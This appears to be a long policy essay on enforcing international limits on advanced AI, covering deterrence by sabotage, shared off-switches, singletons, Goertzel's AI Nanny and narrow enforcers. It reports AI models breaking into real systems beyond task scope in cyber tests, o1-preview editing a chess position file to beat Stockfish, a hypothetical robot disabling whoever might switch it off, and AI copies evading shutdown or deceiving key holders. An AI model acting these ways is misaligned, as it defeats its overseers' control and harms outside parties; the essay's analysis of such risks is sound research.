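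The result is different if the government expects a decisive strategic advantage. Say that it values dominating the world at 1,000, and that the worst penalty others would dare to impose is worth 100. Even certain punishment would then fail to deter it. In practice, it might never pay the penalty, because a state with that much power could ignore sanctions and defeat an attack. It has to fear only being stopped in time. If q is the chance of that, the state holds back when

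q × F > (1 − q) × G.

With these values, q must be above 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91 per cent. At the 58 per cent calculated earlier, the penalty would have to be more than seven times as severe as the worst available. No penalty would deter a leader who would accept any loss to win. Against such a leader, the enforcer must be able to stop the project, and faster detection and response will help more than harsher threats.

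### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already stop one another's AI projects, with or without a treaty. Sabotaging a rival's project is easier than protecting one, so any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage its project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

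Their argument rests on how vulnerable these projects are. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the construction. Hackers or insiders could also corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the owner might not realise the project had been attacked.

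Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that is well behind in AI could do much of this. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If so, the enforcer could be the weaker party in AI, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

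But sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers monitor training closely and can restore a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. A delay helps an enforcer because it lengthens B, but it is a poor deterrent.

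Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, made the related objection that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. The penalty F is then little more than the money spent, so the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state that tried would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justify harsher measures.

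Saboteurs also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, and cites American officials' surprise when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report, or spread across too many laboratories for them to watch. A government could mistake an expansion of ordinary cloud computing for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss an important new design. Spying could itself raise tensions, because the same methods can steal a rival's secrets. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack.

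Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. For AI, they suggest treating fully automated research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation, as clear grounds for sabotage. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. MIRI notes that others think the transition could happen too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. If it took three weeks, the enforcer in the table that needed 60 days to respond would be too late, however strong it was.

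A limits agreement would solve much of the observability problem by giving inspectors a right of entry and a measurable line to check. MIRI recommended drawing that line at a much earlier stage, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres, and its draft agreement did so seven months later. This makes violations easier to see, but inspectors could still miss a breakthrough that needed few chips.

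Attack may not keep its advantage over defence either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. An enforcer weaker than the violator would have a strong interest in such a rule.

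Delaney gives rough odds for the whole theory. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. This figure rests on one analyst's guesses, but it is far below the reliability that premise 1 requires.

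### Whether informed states need much enforcement

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think states would need little enforcement if their leaders understood the danger. Racing to superintelligence could provoke a war or produce an AI that nobody controlled. Even success could destroy democracy at home by giving immense power to the few people in charge of the AI. If leaders took these risks seriously, each state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only because it feared the other would.

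Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability x, holding back is worth 10x on average and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x). Holding back is therefore better whenever x is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, inspectors need to provide only a little reassurance, and force hardly matters.

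The choice depends mainly on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If its leader valued that at 20 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other state did. A leader who expects a decisive strategic advantage and trusts his engineers to control the AI may see the choice that way. Gan also assumes that each country has an incentive to advance secretly, even though both gain from a pause.

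Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a dangerous race could look rational. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent. An enforcer could lower that estimate by making a secret project harder to hide, without attacking one.

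A shared understanding of the danger would therefore leave fewer states to stop, but it might not restrain an overconfident leader, or a company that cared more about profit than about its country's survival. Premise 1 requires the enforcer to succeed against them too.

### Control of the hardware

Stopping an AI doesn't always require understanding it, because access to the machinery it runs on can be enough. A caretaker with the key to the electrical room can shut down a program far more intelligent than he is if it runs only in that building and can't stop him from reaching the switch.

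A company has similar power over the models in its own data centres, because it can order its computers to stop running them. A more intelligent model wouldn't be harder to stop unless it could interfere with the order or escape to other machines.

No government has that control over a rival's data centres. Finke describes proposals to create it by giving members of an agreement keys to one another's AI infrastructure, which they could withhold to halt development. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest "joint off-switches". If chips needed every member's permission each week to keep working, any member could halt a known violation within seven days without attacking anyone.

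Finke hopes states will build such a system but assumes they won't have one. One obstacle is that each state would give its rival the power to shut down banks, hospitals and perhaps weapons that relied on the same chips. The rival might use that power in an unrelated dispute, or a hacker might steal it. Another obstacle is that the chips would sit in their owner's buildings, where its engineers could try to remove the lock. The United States and Russia never agreed on a trusted chip for arms control, and this one would have to resist tampering by the state that owned it.

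Finke expects that, without shared keys, a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The inspectors in MIRI's draft could order a training run to pause, but the host government could remove them from the building and continue the run. The other states would then have to use sanctions, sabotage or force.

### When the forbidden system is finished

Scher and colleagues argue that states must act before anyone trains a dangerous AI. Once someone has, an agreement would have to control running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. The methods that let a weak enforcer stop a strong state would also become less reliable.

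The enforcer's best case is a system that has just finished training and still runs in one known data centre. The enforcer could destroy it by cutting the power or bombing the building, if no copies exist elsewhere. But the enforcer can't easily confirm that there are no copies, and the state that owns the system can now use it to defend the building.

Threatening that state may not work either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares its position with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that strikes first must fear the missiles that survive. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

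V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π,

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. With the invented values I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.1, the prize would have to be worth more than 9,100. Without any retaliation, D would be zero and the threshold would fall to 100. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to human-level AI would be in that position, because it would dominate its rivals in every field.

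Delaney reports an argument against this assumption. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before its rivals noticed. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive. The enforcer's side could then threaten nuclear retaliation without an AI as capable as the violator's. But the threat would be hard to believe if the violator expanded its power gradually, the tactic that Schelling thought could paralyse a world police force.

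An AI acting on its own would be even harder to threaten, since it might have no territory or trade to lose. The enforcer would have to find and shut down its copies. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of copies doubles each day and that the enforcer removes 40 per cent of them before each doubling. The number then grows by 20 per cent a day (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). The enforcer has to remove more than half of the copies each day to make the number shrink.

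Governments would still have authority over power stations and data centres, but they would need to know which machines to switch off. A more capable AI could spread faster and hide better, and might alter the records that the enforcer used to find it. The enforcer's chance of finding those machines would therefore depend partly on its skill relative to the violator's.

Governments could avoid the search by shutting down electricity across whole regions. The most extreme attacks Delaney considers include nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across much of a continent. A weaker enforcer might be able to do either, but the harm to everyone else would be enormous, and copies in other countries could survive. To stop the AI with less destruction, the enforcer would probably need an AI about as skilled as the one it was hunting, and would have to build it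 beforehand.

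## Whether the most capable enforcer is the most dangerous system

An AI skilled enough to hunt down a finished superintelligence would be close to a superintelligence itself. According to premise 4, that would make it the most dangerous system in the world. Political philosophers have argued over a human version of this claim since the seventeenth century.

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He argued that people without "a common power to keep them all in awe" are in a state of war, because each has reason to attack before the others do. In his view, they can escape only by giving their strength to a sovereign that none of them can resist. He admitted that the sovereign might treat them badly, but thought that even bad government did far less harm than civil war.

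In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke compared people who accept an absolute ruler for protection from one another to someone who takes care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be eaten by lions. He thought one man who commanded 100,000 was more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately, because the commander would have 100,000 times the force and his intentions might be no better than anyone else's.

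The American political scientist Barry Weingast wrote in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Similarly, an enforcer that can close any state's illegal data centres can also close the legal ones.

Weingast later offered an explanation for why many governments that can confiscate wealth mostly don't. A ruler needs the support of at least some citizens, and if a constitution makes it obvious when the ruler has gone too far, they can all withdraw their support at once. Hobbes also wrote that the power of the mighty rests on the opinion and belief of the people. An AI enforcer would escape this check if it had its own robots and power stations, because it would need neither soldiers nor taxpayers. If it still relied on states for chips, electricity and repairs, those states could restrain it by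 withholding them.

### An enforcer that nobody can threaten

A sovereign of Hobbes's kind that ruled the whole world would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

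On the broad reading of premise 2, an enforcer would have to survive an attack by the strongest violator, so it would need most of the power to prevent threats. It wouldn't need to control taxes or territory to close a data centre, but if nobody could threaten its supremacy, nobody could stop it from taking that control. Bostrom defines a singleton by what an agency is able to do, so this enforcer would be one even if it showed restraint. If states could still switch it off by a joint decision, it would be their instrument, and the singleton, if there were one, would be the group of states.

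A singleton isn't necessarily bad. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and that people would hardly notice. A good singleton could end arms races. It could also prevent any one state or company from gaining a decisive advantage and using it to harm everyone else, which is what a limits agreement is for.

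A bad singleton would be very hard to correct. When one country ruins its economy today, people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. Under a singleton, there might be no other countries to make this possible. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might even make a singleton permanently stable, and that one will more likely than not form eventually. If one does, refusing to build a powerful enforcer may only let someone else take that role.

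### What makes a system dangerous

Capability is only part of what makes a system dangerous. A chess program that no human can beat is harmless, while a simple program that controls nuclear missiles could kill millions of people. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, assesses the agents that AI companies use internally by their means, motive and opportunity to do harm. For an enforcer, it helps to assess four things separately: its capability, its aims, its access to tools such as weapons or other people's computers, and the ability of others to stop it.

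| | What the requirement to outmatch every violator does |
|---|---|
| Capability | Raises it to the highest in the world on the broad reading, or the highest at one task on the narrow reading |
| Aims | Leaves them open |
| Access to means of action | Raises it if the enforcer itself has to stop violators, but much less if it only finds and checks them |
| Ability of others to stop it | Reduces it, because defences against a violator also work against everyone else |

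These affect one another. A very capable AI might gain access that nobody gave it by breaking into computers or persuading people to help. Good aims could make the other three much less worrying, but the requirement does not help produce good aims, so the enforcer's designers would have to achieve them separately.

States could try to keep the ability to stop the enforcer by building in an off-switch, but a violator could use the switch too. Suppose, for illustration, that five states each hold a key, that a violator has a 10 per cent chance of stealing any one key, and that each state has an 80 per cent chance of using its key if the enforcer goes wrong.

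| Keys needed to switch the enforcer off | Chance that a violator steals enough keys | Chance that the states stop a bad enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise if the states decide independently, but a superintelligent enforcer might deceive or frighten their leaders. If that reduced each state's chance of acting to 40 per cent, the chance that three would act would fall from 94 to 32 per cent. An enforcer might also disable the switch. An off-switch is therefore most reliable when the enforcer is not much more capable than the people holding the keys.

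### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known design for an all-powerful enforcer is the AI Nanny. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes building one to delay the Singularity, a period of explosive technological change driven by superhuman AI, until people have worked out how to make it go well.

Goertzel doubted that people could stop technology from advancing. He expected that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and intelligence, and that human regulators would be too slow to prevent it. He thought that if the United States gave up AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that people could trust to improve itself indefinitely. He wanted the Nanny to be temporary because he considered permanent limits on technology undesirable.

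It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, which Goertzel suggested might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world, and would control a huge number of robots as well as being connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its programmed goals would include:

- keeping those goals unchanged, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence
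- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoiding actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- staying open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals

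Goertzel offered this as a rough sketch. He disliked the idea but compared it to government, which he also found offensive but thought necessary. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger later explored a version that would rely on narrow AI.

Goertzel considered the objection that somebody might build an AI smarter than the Nanny. He replied that the Nanny would be like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This is a good answer, but it is weaker if the builders already have an AI close to the Nanny's level or work in a hidden laboratory.

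A hidden rival could also grow faster, because the Nanny would not be allowed to improve itself rapidly. If the rival started at a quarter of the Nanny's capability and doubled every six months, it would catch up in a year. So the Nanny's safety depends on finding rivals early, much as a weak enforcer's success does.

Goertzel's sketch requires the Nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI but doesn't specify which one or what its goals should be. A violator that secretly built one might claim that its AI is the rightful successor. A real design would need a test of the successor's aims, and the Nanny would have to apply that test to a system more capable than itself.

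Goertzel also rejected the fear that the Nanny would become a dictator. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI has no reason to replace the goals its makers gave it with selfish ones. He is right that an intelligent system need not be greedy. But an AI can seek power without changing its goals, because power helps with almost any goal, as the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008.

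In reply, Goertzel called Omohundro's reasoning mainly evolutionary and said it applied to AIs competing for survival with others of similar strength. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences. But Omohundro's argument rests mostly on what a rational system would do to achieve its goals, so it doesn't require competitors. And an enforcer exists because someone might get past the defences, so it would always have to prepare for competition.

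The Nanny's goals would give it a reason to seek power too. If it must prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals, a new off-switch might count as one. The rule against doing what most people would oppose might restrain it, but only if it judged their wishes correctly. Goertzel accepted that the Nanny might misunderstand its goals, including the goal of listening to people who told it that it had misunderstood. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

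Goertzel's confidence depended partly on how the Nanny would work. He expected its designers to write its goals explicitly, and conceded that controlling it might be harder if they had only a weak understanding of how it represented the world. Developers of today's leading models have only a weak understanding of this kind, and they shape the models' behaviour through training instead of writing out their goals.

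### Evidence from current models

The best evidence suggests that today's strongest models pose little danger largely because they are not capable enough. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

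The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. But METR (2025) had given a similar reason a year earlier, when it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

An enforcer that had to surpass every other system could not rely on this protection. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 2 per cent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 per cent. If the enforcer were just as likely to be misaligned but had an 80 per cent chance of being capable enough, the risk would be 4 per cent, or 40 times higher. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how greater capability raises the risk when the chance of misalignment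 stays the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much would then depend on the enforcer's aims. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour in a way the company doesn't know about. But if a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. An enforcer's developers could not claim that its covert capabilities were weak, so they would need much stronger evidence for the other claims.

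The protection is also weakening for ordinary models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An agreement that froze capabilities would preserve some of this protection for everyone except the enforcer.

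There is also some mixed evidence about aims. The AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real developer was part of a larger set. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people or organisations. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for publicly released models were off.

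Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts of tests and training. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found four cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic already knew about all four, and the search found no others as serious. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

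Serious failures therefore seem very rare across all uses, but they happened in 21 per cent of runs in one hacking test. The test is the better guide to an enforcer, because an enforcer that attacks illegal projects would also need hacking skills, internet access and permission to break into systems. In the incidents Anthropic studied, the models pursued the tasks people had given them too aggressively. An enforcer with that fault might break into a hospital's network because its power use looked suspicious, even if the enforcer was not seeking power for itself. Newer models behave better in such tests, though perhaps partly because they recognise the tests.

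### Whoever commands the enforcer

An enforcer with no aims of its own could still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. She expects people to rely on AI in the same way, to repair software as fast as other AIs find its flaws, detect new kinds of fraud and perhaps defend against intelligent drones.

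The comparison supports using AI for enforcement, but not the claim that the enforcer's AI must be the best. Police can use a radio and a roadblock to catch a car that is faster than theirs. They need cars that are fast enough, and information and legal powers that the driver lacks.

Cotra worries most about a situation in which others can no longer respond fast enough. The top AI companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. The rest of the world might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the AI were loyal to the company or its chief executive, a government that used it for policing and defence would in effect be relying on double agents.

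If an enforcer outmatched every other system, whoever commanded it could accuse a political opponent of hiding chips, and nobody else would have an AI good enough to check the accusation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to develop weapons, plan a takeover or hack military robots to take control of them. The group might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders kept other forces from intervening. An enforcer with the authority to disable military data centres would already have some of the access that a coup requires.

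Exclusive access already occurs without an enforcer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a model known only as Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic kept for internal use. This shows that the public may not have access to the strongest system, or even know its name, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was planning to seize power.

Cotra suggests two remedies. One is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access. The other is to require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

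Selling the enforcer's model to everyone would defeat its purpose, because violators could buy it. Training it to obey the law is more promising. For example, it could refuse any order to attack a data centre that a council of member states had not authorised. Goertzel suggested that an open, international and democratic development process would make a secret override less likely. He also thought that developers might avoid adding one for fear of being tortured for the password, but that seems a better reason to keep an override secret than to leave it out.

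Cotra notes that both remedies need a third party to verify compliance. For an enforcer, that party would have to confirm that the world's most capable model had no hidden loyalty, even though the model might recognise the tests. This again requires checking a stronger system, and it is harder here because the people who run the enforcer might be the violators.

### The exemption problem

A limit would stop everyone else from developing stronger AI, but an enforcer that had to outmatch every possible violator would have to keep improving, so its developers would need their own programme to build AI beyond the limit. Locke criticised absolute monarchy for a similar exemption, writing that it was as if people had agreed to put "all of them but one" under the restraint of laws.

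The larger the forbidden run that could go unnoticed, the further the enforcer would have to exceed the limit. If the enforcer used the same algorithms as the violator, it would need at least as much training compute. The table compares that compute with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, using the same chip speeds as before.

| Largest run that could escape notice | Training compute | Multiple of the limit |
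|---|---|---|
| Hidden laboratory, one year | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 |
| Defecting state, 58 days | about 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 |
| Defecting state, one year | about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 630 |

Better inspection would allow a weaker enforcer. If inspectors could find every large cluster within two months, the enforcer would need about a sixth as much training compute as it would if a state could hide one for a year.

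More efficient algorithms would make the exemption larger in practice. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same hidden chips could do the work of 243 times as many of today's chips after five years. Even if no violator existed, the enforcer's developers would have to keep up with their estimate of what one might have achieved in secret, and out of caution they would estimate high.

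The programme that builds the enforcer would also be the world's most attractive target for thieves. A violator that copied the enforcer's weights would immediately match its capability without training a model. If the chance of theft were 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 40 per cent. Even leaked research could help violators improve, and the enforcer would then have to improve further to restore its lead.

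States would probably disagree about who should run the programme, as the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about nuclear weapons for the UN Peace Force. A state left out of the programme might suspect that the others were using the agreement to build a superintelligence without competition. That suspicion could give it a stronger motive to cheat than it had before the agreement.

AI companies already argue about a voluntary version of this exemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a defence of Anthropic by Dario Amodei, who argues that the company is hugely more effective at raising standards across the industry if it is at the frontier. Critics had complained about the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei accepted could have been handled better. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)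 presents a statement with the opposite view. Its signatories object that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that a few people might gain too much power from it.

Amodei's argument is about influencing other companies, so it doesn't show that an enforcer must lead in capability. The dispute does show that outsiders struggle to distinguish a responsible leader from an ordinary competitor, since both build the most capable system they can. Exempting an enforcer would make misjudging it more serious because, unlike Anthropic, it is supposed to have no rivals close behind it.

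### Compared with an unpoliced violator

Even if premise 4 is true, it may not be a reason to reject a powerful enforcer. A dangerous enforcer might be the safer choice if the alternative is that a reckless state or company builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. Goertzel conceded that the Nanny would be risky and unpleasant, but argued that it should be judged against the alternatives. Hobbes defended the sovereign in much the same way.

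Let u be the risk of catastrophe from violators if nobody polices them, s the share of that risk that the enforcer removes, and e the risk that the enforcer adds through bad aims, misuse or theft. The enforcer reduces the total risk if

e < s × u.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from violators, u, is 15 per cent. The most capable enforcer would remove nine tenths of it, or 13.5 percentage points, and add 8 points of its own, so the world is safer with it than with no enforcer. But the comparison should also include a weaker enforcer. If that one removed only six tenths of u, or 9 points, and added 1 point, the world would be safer still.

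| | Total risk if u is 15% | Total risk if u is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 15% | 30% |
| Weaker enforcer | 7% | 13% |
| Most capable enforcer | 9.5% | 11% |

With these values, the weaker enforcer is better if u is below about 23 per cent. The case for the most capable enforcer is therefore strongest when violations are likely and disastrous and weaker methods would miss many of them. Splitting power among several enforcers might change the figures.

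The comparison with a violator also leaves out an important difference. The violator might never build its AI, but states that choose this kind of enforcer definitely build theirs. Suppose that there is a 30 per cent chance that a violator would finish a superintelligence, and a 50 per cent chance that it would be misaligned. If the enforcer prevents nine tenths of such cases, its own chance of being misaligned has to be below

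0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5 per cent.

The enforcer's AI would have to be nearly four times less likely to be misaligned than the violator's, even before counting the risks of misuse and theft. If a violation were 90 per cent likely, the threshold would rise to about 40 per cent, and the enforcer's AI would need to be only slightly safer than the violator's.

States working together might well build a much safer system than a violator would, since they could take more time, test more openly and employ the best researchers. But the need to stay ahead would limit how long they could test. And if nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, extra care might make little difference, and the enforcer and the violator would both be likely to fail for the same reason.

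States could train the enforcer only after they discover a violation, which would avoid building it for a threat that never appears. A coalition with 500,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring could match the defecting state's 58-day run in about six days. Like Schelling's states with their plans for rapid rearmament, it would rely on what it could build quickly. Waiting would also greatly shorten the time in which anyone could steal or misuse the enforcer. But its operators would have only days to test the most capable system in the world before letting it act, and they might have even less time if the violator's AI were already finished.

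## Narrow, specialised enforcers

An enforcer as narrow as a chess program might avoid much of this danger. If policing AI is enough like chess, states could build an enforcer that outmatches violators at the tasks that matter but can't threaten anyone else.

### Four kinds of narrowness

An AI can be narrow in what it knows, for instance if it was trained only on shipping records. It can be narrow in what it may do, if its operators allow it only to send alerts, or in what it can reach, if it runs on a computer with no network connection. It can also have no goals of its own and only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests restrictions like these, and adds that an AI that can plan only a short way ahead is less able to devise a dangerous plan.

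One restriction doesn't guarantee the others:

| | Knowledge | Permitted actions | Reach | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Chess | Making moves | A chessboard | Winning |
| Program that launches missiles when radar shows an attack | Radar signals | Launching | Whole cities | None |
| General chatbot on an isolated computer | Very broad | Answering | Whoever reads the answers | Possibly hidden ones |
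| Hacking agent in a badly isolated test | Very broad | Attacking a simulated network | The real internet | Completing its task |

The missile program is dangerous even though it contains almost no knowledge. The hacking agent resembles the Anthropic models that broke into real systems after a setup mistake connected them to the internet. Those models had a narrow task, but the mistake gave them wide access. An enforcer that is narrow in one respect may therefore still be dangerous in another.

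### LeCun's specialist

The best-known argument for a narrow enforcer began as a joke. In 2016 Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, wrote that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing resources the narrow AI would win, because it would devote all of them to that goal while its opponent spent some on taking over the world.

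Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, ignored the proposal because LeCun had marked the post as not really serious. He answered only LeCun's wider doubts about the danger. He wrote that people were worried about an AI harming them incidentally while pursuing some other goal, not about malevolence.

LeCun repeated the claim without the disclaimer in a 2019 online debate about AI risk (The Next Web, 2019). The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it has a button that disables that person, its best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards, and that if these failed, a specialised machine would defeat the rogue one every time. He compared such machines to police with authority over AI systems but not over people. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist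 on LeCun's side, suggested protector robots at least as well armed as the dangerous ones. Russell called Zador's reply terrifying, and Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to mean that armed protectors could go wrong too.

Russell's example applies to LeCun's specialist as well, because few tasks are narrower than fetching coffee. Suppose there is a chance p that someone will switch the specialist off before it finishes, finishing is worth R to it, and its designers attach a penalty c to disabling people. It gains by disabling them when

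p × R > c.

Designers can make c very large, as LeCun proposed. But they also have to foresee everything that should count as disabling someone, such as locking a door or changing a password.

LeCun's point about resources holds only for a while. Suppose each side has 100,000 chips and the general AI uses a fifth of its chips for defence. The specialist has a five-to-one advantage until the general AI notices the attack and moves the rest of its chips to defence. After that, the two sides have equal chips, and the specialist has to win by being better at the task.

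### Specialists inside and outside fixed rules

There are good reasons to expect specialists to be better at their own tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that a system with finite resources has less to spend on each task if it has to cover more of them. Learning one task can also make a system worse at another. The paper's examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It presents no new measurements, and it accepts that a general system could keep up by containing specialists. A general system could also use a separate specialist. If it downloads Stockfish, a free chess program, it can play chess as well as Stockfish does.

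A general AI may also be able to beat a narrow one without playing better. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position, leaving Stockfish with a hopeless game. Stockfish was still a much stronger player, but it worked out the best move from whatever position it received and could not detect the change. A narrow enforcer that reads shipping records perfectly would be just as helpless if a violator could edit the records.

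Go provides better support for LeCun's claim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it didn't play Go well by normal standards. It led KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts later learned to do the same without a computer's help.

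A specialist can therefore beat a much stronger system, contrary to the broad reading of premise 2. But the attacker learned by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. An enforcer would need a copy of the violator's AI to practise on, and the violator might keep changing that AI. The enforcer could also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. KataGo is itself a narrow program with superhuman skill, and its makers had missed a weakness in it. A violator that stole a copy of the enforcer's detection software could practise against it in private.

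General models have overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024 two mathematical systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later a version of the company's general model Gemini reached gold-medal standard within the time allowed to human contestants. In hacking, a mixture of general and specialised systems seems to work well. The winning system in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government competition, combined general language models with specialised programs for finding bugs.

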